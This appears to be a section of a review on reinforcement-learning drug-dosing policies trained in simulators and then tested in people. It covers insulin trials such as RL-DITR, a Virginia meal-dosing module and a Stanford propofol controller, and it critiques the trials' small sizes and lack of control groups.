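Data from another 20 people suggested seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity. On average, sensitivity was lowest at breakfast, though the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, built this variation into a new version. They also added the rise in glucose that many people have before waking, newer models of injected and inhaled insulin, and new models of sensor error.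 They consider this version valid for a single day instead of a single meal.

Getting that far took about a decade of work, with repeated access to patients, in a disease with unusually good data. A cancer simulator that nobody has compared with a trial in this way may well have errors as large as the missing lows.

### RL-DITR, from hospital records to the ward

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in a learned simulator and then tried it with hospital patients. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Its simulator is a neural network with no physiological equations, which learned to predict each patient's next state from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. The policy trained on those predictions.

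The network divides each day into seven steps around meals and bedtime. On test patients, its glucose predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, or 2.3 in a second, external group. For comparison, the whole target range before meals, 5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L, is only 2.2 wide. Wang and colleagues didn't leave the policy to rely on this model alone. Training minimised three quantities together:

$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{imitation}}$$

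The first term favours doses that preceded good glucose readings in the records. The second favours doses that preceded good readings when the policy tried them on the simulated patient. The third penalises differences from the clinicians' doses. The resulting policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of only 1.1 units per dose in the main test set. Like the BCQ threshold, the penalty guards against model exploitation but leaves the policy little room to do better than the clinicians.

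The researchers then took the sensible precaution of moving towards patients in stages. They first compared the policy with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients. The policy's doses differed from those chosen by three senior specialists by 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for experienced ones. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons. Finally, endocrinologists judged 40 of the policy's plans at the bedside and adopted 77.5% of them at their second review. All three stages scored the policy by experts' opinions of the doses, so none tested whether the learned simulator correctly predicted the doses' effects.

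### Sixteen patients and no control group

The trial ran from June to October 2022. The policy adjusted insulin for 16 inpatients for up to five days. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, the usual safe range (70 to 180 mg/dL), rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

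These are good results for the patients, but we can't tell from them how much the policy contributed. Everyone received standard hospital meals, and doctors had already chosen a starting dose of insulin. Glucose usually improves when people with poorly controlled diabetes enter a specialist ward. It fell by 2.5 mmol/L under the policy, the same fall that Wang and colleagues had expected from a starting level of 11 mmol/L when clinicians adjusted the insulin. They had made that estimate from earlier studies and their own inpatients to decide how many patients the trial needed.

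The trial's results are consistent with the policy doing as well as the hospital's clinicians, but provide no evidence that it does better. Matching those clinicians would still be useful, because they were specialists and many hospitals have none to spare.

The safety result is also partly due to the doctors, who had to confirm the dose twice a day and could reject it. They accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. If the policy ever recommended a dangerous dose, it was probably among the 9.8% they did not accept. Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a rare harm. Even if 17% of patients treated this way had severe hypoglycaemia within five days, a group of 16 would have no cases about 5% of the time.

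The trial also took place at one of the hospitals that supplied the training records, so it shows little about how the policy would do with other patients, food or doctors. Wang and colleagues call for larger controlled trials.

### A later trial with a control group

Ying and colleagues have since run a randomised trial of a similar kind, comparing a machine-learning system with senior endocrinologists over five days in Chinese hospitals, again in inpatients with type 2 diabetes. It is one of seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment reviewed in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026). Patients on the system spent 76.4% of the time in the safe range, compared with 73.6% for the doctors' patients. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval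 −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors.

Rodrigues and colleagues don't identify this system as RL-DITR or describe it as trained by RL, so their result isn't direct evidence about simulator-trained policies, but it does help interpret the earlier one. Time in range rose by 24 percentage points over five days with RL-DITR, but without a control group, the software's effect can't be separated from that of the hospital stay. In much the same setting, this system added about 3 points compared with a control group, and possibly none. Doctors could overrule this system too, though they accepted 98.9% of its recommendations.

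### The meal-dosing trial in Virginia

A trial at the University of Virginia was designed to isolate the effect of an RL component. People with type 1 diabetes usually have to enter when and how much they eat into their insulin system. The Virginia researchers added a module called BPS_RL to their own automated system, AIDANET, to deliver insulin for meals that users haven't entered. Under the plan described in UVA (2025), 16 adults would use the original system at home for a week, then each version for 18 hours during a supervised stay, and then the new version at home for a week under remote monitoring.

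Only the supervised stay is randomised. Each participant uses both systems and serves as their own control, with half starting on the original system and half on the new one. At home, everyone uses the original first, so an improvement in the last week could also come from practice. The entry conditions make the trial safer but narrow the group it studies. Each participant needs a companion who can deal with severe hypoglycaemia, and the trial excludes anyone who has had a seizure or lost consciousness from it in the past year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

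It isn't clear what the module trained on. The registry entry describes it only as "Reinforcement Learning trained". According to UVA, a computer simulation by Ali Tavasoli, who also helped tune the module, helped win the FDA's permission for the trial. The module was therefore probably trained in a simulator, but not necessarily the one used to support the application.

The trial appears to have no published results. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry gives a planned completion date of 31 July 2025 and was last updated that May, when the trial was still recruiting. ClinicalTrials.Veeva also lists it as enrolling. An entry that old may be out of date, so the lack of results doesn't mean that the module failed.

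Even a completed trial of this size could miss a worthwhile benefit. If the difference in time in range between the two systems has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across people, a trial of 16 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 6 points. It would take about 34 people to have the same chance of detecting a 4-point gain.

Some of the same researchers now predict a gain of 4 percentage points in time in range from another method. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) describes a method that adjusts an insulin controller's settings every day according to the patient's recent glucose. It optimises a few settings step by step and does not use RL. In the 100 virtual adults of the UVA/Padova simulator, it raised time in range by 2 points after four weeks, 3 after eight and 4 after 17. Nobody has yet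 reported the corresponding figures for people.

### Propofol in healthy volunteers

The clearest case of a policy trained on pharmacological equations and then used in people comes from anaesthesia. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, tested an RL controller on 15 healthy volunteers at Stanford. Every five seconds, the controller read the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 (fully awake) calculated from the brain's electrical activity, and set the propofol infusion rate.

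The simulator had a three-compartment pharmacokinetic model, a fourth compartment for the delay before the drug takes effect, and a curve relating drug concentration to bispectral index, fitted to the median response of 18 volunteers. The policy was trained with a version of Q-learning on 50 million simulated sessions, which took about a week of computing. Every session simulated the same patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. The only physiological parameter that varied was the rate at which the drug reaches its site of action, by up to 25% in either direction.

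That range, 0.13 to 0.21 per minute, was too narrow, because the rate had varied from 0.08 to 0.25 among the 18 volunteers. Even within the training range, the same single dose lowered the simulated index to 76 in the slowest patient and 54 in the fastest, roughly the difference between light and deep sedation. Moore and colleagues did test the finished policy on a more varied set of virtual patients before any volunteer received the drug.

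In pilot tests in people, the controller then oscillated, giving too much propofol and then too little. Moore and colleagues attribute this to noise in the index, the filter that smoothed it, and the delay before the drug acts. They fixed it by changing how the controller grouped its readings, so that small fluctuations mattered less. The policy's short horizon may also have contributed. With the published discount factor of 0.69 per five-second step, an effect one minute away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one, but propofol takes nearly three minutes to reach its peak effect.

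These were good conditions for finding a simulator's errors. The volunteers were healthy, the drug wears off quickly, and the researchers could watch the controller make mistakes and correct it, as engineers do with a robot. The controller could choose only from 15 fixed infusion rates, with a maximum of 60 mg a minute, so no error in the policy could make it exceed that rate.

Moore and colleagues report that the final controller was more accurate and more stable than others in the published literature. The study had no control group, and the comparison with the literature is only rough because the subjects were healthy volunteers who were not having surgery. Surgical patients are harder to keep asleep, since an incision can rouse a patient whose dose was adequate a minute before.

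Few studies in patients seem to have followed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three RL studies of anaesthetic dosing from 2023 to 2025, and all three took place in simulation.

### Chemotherapy, radiotherapy and anticoagulants

No published trial appears to have used a simulator-trained RL policy to choose patients' doses of chemotherapy, radiation or an anticoagulant. Researchers have tested the oncology and warfarin policies described earlier only on virtual patients or past records.

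The gap exists because clinicians can detect and correct a bad dose much sooner in some treatments than in others. An anaesthetist can see within minutes that a dose was wrong and turn the pump down. In oncology, toxicity takes much longer to appear, and it may take years to learn whether a less intensive schedule shortened the patient's life. Success with insulin and propofol is therefore weak evidence that cancer policies would transfer to patients, even if the cancer simulators were equally accurate.

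### Predicted and observed gains

To measure transfer, researchers would need a simulated forecast of a policy's gain over usual treatment and a controlled trial of the same comparison. Dividing the observed gain by the predicted gain would show how much of the predicted benefit patients received. None of the insulin policies above has both figures published. RL-DITR has an observed change but no simulated forecast of it, and the Virginia module has no results. The table shows the evidence available from the three human studies.

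| | RL-DITR | Virginia meal module | Propofol controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 inpatients | 16 planned | 15 healthy volunteers |
| Comparison | First day with last day | Same system without the module | Published results of other controllers |
| Supervision | Doctor confirmed doses twice a day | Supervised stay, then remote monitoring | Surgical facilities at a hospital |
| Range of doses | 1 to 40 units of insulin | Not published | 0 to 60 mg of propofol a minute |

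The closest thing to a broader comparison comes from meal-detection software. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of insulin systems that don't require users to report meals. Tests in simulation generally reported more false alarms than tests in people. Different studies tested different algorithms, so this doesn't show that any one algorithm did better in patients than in simulation. But it suggests, as do the 2013 simulator's long lows, that simulated results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

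The supervision in these studies was right, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The RL-DITR trial tested a policy together with a specialist who could overrule it. A hospital that adopted the policy to save specialists' time would be using it with less supervision, which the trial did not test. Publishing the rejected doses, with the doctors' reasons and the simulator's predictions for those doses, would help separate the policy's effect from the specialist's. Developers could also publish the simulator's forecast before the first patient enrols. This would take almost no extra work because they already have the simulator, and it would let a trial of 16 people test the simulator as well as the policy.
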